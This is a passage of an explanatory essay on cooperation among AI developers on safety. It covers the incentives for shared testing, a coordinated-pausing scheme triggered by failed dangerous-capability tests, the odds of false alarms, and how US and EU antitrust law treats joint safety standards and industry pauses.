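Cooperation can also make both labs safer. Suppose instead that customers ignore the test, but a serious accident at either lab would damage public trust in both. One lab's extra work still costs 2 and reduces the expected damage to each lab by 1.5. A lab that acts alone loses 0.5, so neither acts. If both do the work, each spends 2, avoids 3 in expected damage, and ends up 1 better off. They need an agreement because each would prefer to leave the work to the other.

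Whether a pact between developers helps depends on whether customers already reward safety enough to make developers compete on it. If they do, a pact can stop that competition. Otherwise, a pact may be the only way short of a law to get the safety work done. There is little evidence that customers choose AI models for their safety scores, which strengthens the case for agreeing on a minimum.

Joint work spreads costs, makes results comparable, and can save testers time. An evaluator that has learned one set of tools could spend its limited time looking for problems instead of setting up software for each company.

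The most ambitious proposal for cooperation is for rivals to stop together when a test finds something dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes a five-step scheme for doing this.

1. Developers or outside evaluators test advanced models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers are told about the danger and pause related work as well.
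4. The developers study the dangerous ability and put suitable precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

The pause could cover training similar models, releasing them or giving more people access to them, depending on the danger. Because rivals stop too, a developer that reports a bad result falls less far behind than it would by stopping alone, as OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026.

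Alaga and Schuett described four ways to coordinate a pause among developers after a model fails a safety test. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, all hire the same auditor and accept its decisions, or follow a law. A common auditor suits shared testing best. The auditor could tell the other companies to pause without revealing the details of the model that failed, so rivals would learn less about how close they are to the leader. It could also check that everyone had paused.

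This scheme has serious weaknesses. Developers would have to agree in advance on what counts as failing, and a company near the threshold would have a strong incentive to dispute the test. A company that is behind might welcome a pause for the leader but claim that the pause doesn't cover its own work. Developers that never joined, in China or elsewhere, could use the time to catch up. A short pause with a clear end would limit these problems but leave less time to find a real solution.

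False alarms could also be expensive. Suppose each of five developers has four models tested a year, and a harmless model has a 2% chance of failing by mistake. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If every failure stopped all five companies, they would face an unnecessary pause in about one year out of three. Having a second team quickly repeat each failed test would prevent most of these pauses, if the two teams didn't make the same mistake.

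### What competition law allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the worst kinds, such as price fixing, without considering justifications. They judge most joint standards under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits for competition. A shared test does well under this rule because it helps customers compare products.

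An agreement to slow down is much riskier under antitrust law, even when its motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this argument because companies can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Labs that agreed to pause because they believed it would prevent a catastrophe could lose in court for the same reason.

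The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection in antitrust cases. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their standards work, including their use of a standard to assess products. A body that notifies the antitrust agencies in time also pays only actual damages if it loses a lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages.

SAFA might not meet the conditions for this protection. The body has to be open to interested parties, balance their interests and offer a way to appeal. Three founders who write the rules for an industry would have trouble showing that they balance those interests. In the NSS Labs case, the Justice Department argued that a court should examine whether AMTSO met these conditions before applying the law's protection. The 2004 law protects the standards body but not the companies that take part in it. Companies can get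 similar protection for joint research by registering it under an older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

European law is broadly similar. It bans agreements that restrict competition but allows some if consumers share in the benefits, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard is normally lawful if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, access is fair and companies remain free not to comply. A standard that developers can ignore is the easiest to defend in court, but it is also the least useful against a careless company. A government would usually have to adopt the standard to make it binding without much legal risk.

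FINRA largely avoids this dilemma because Congress provided for such a body and the SEC supervises it. Courts have held that securities law can displace antitrust law where the two conflict and the SEC is actively in charge. SAFA's founders would start sooner by going ahead without the government, but they would give up that protection.

Most antitrust specialists think existing law leaves enough room for joint safety work. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), experts considered whether rivals who slow the release of new abilities for safety reasons should get special treatment under antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called it safety. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room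 for collective safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

Companies can ask for that guidance now. The Justice Department issues business review letters saying whether it currently intends to challenge a company's plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues advisory opinions. SAFA's founders could submit their charter before launch. Getting a letter would take time, and they would have to describe the plan in detail, but outsiders would also benefit from seeing those details.

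Officials' public comments have so far been wary. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the United States should lead in AI but that companies must not break the rules on "information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). In September, after Amodei asked for an exemption that would let rivals coordinate a slowdown, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). He was giving his personal opinion, and he feared that these companies wanted to protect themselves from new competitors.

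The AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics on the left also attacked the request, which Hanley and Rao (2026) called a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable for a joint slowdown, which directly removes competition. It is a weaker argument against common tests, incident reports or a minimum standard that members can exceed, none of which need an antitrust exemption if the companies design them carefully. Developers that combine these measures with a request to slow down together make the useful measures harder to approve.

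They also face private lawsuits, which a favorable letter from the Justice Department can't prevent. In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow development at the expense of paying subscribers (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The plaintiffs will need to show that the companies made an agreement, since several executives publicly supporting the same idea isn't enough. Regular private meetings about how fast to develop AI would make an agreement much easier to prove, so SAFA would be wise to publish its minutes and keep release dates off the agenda.
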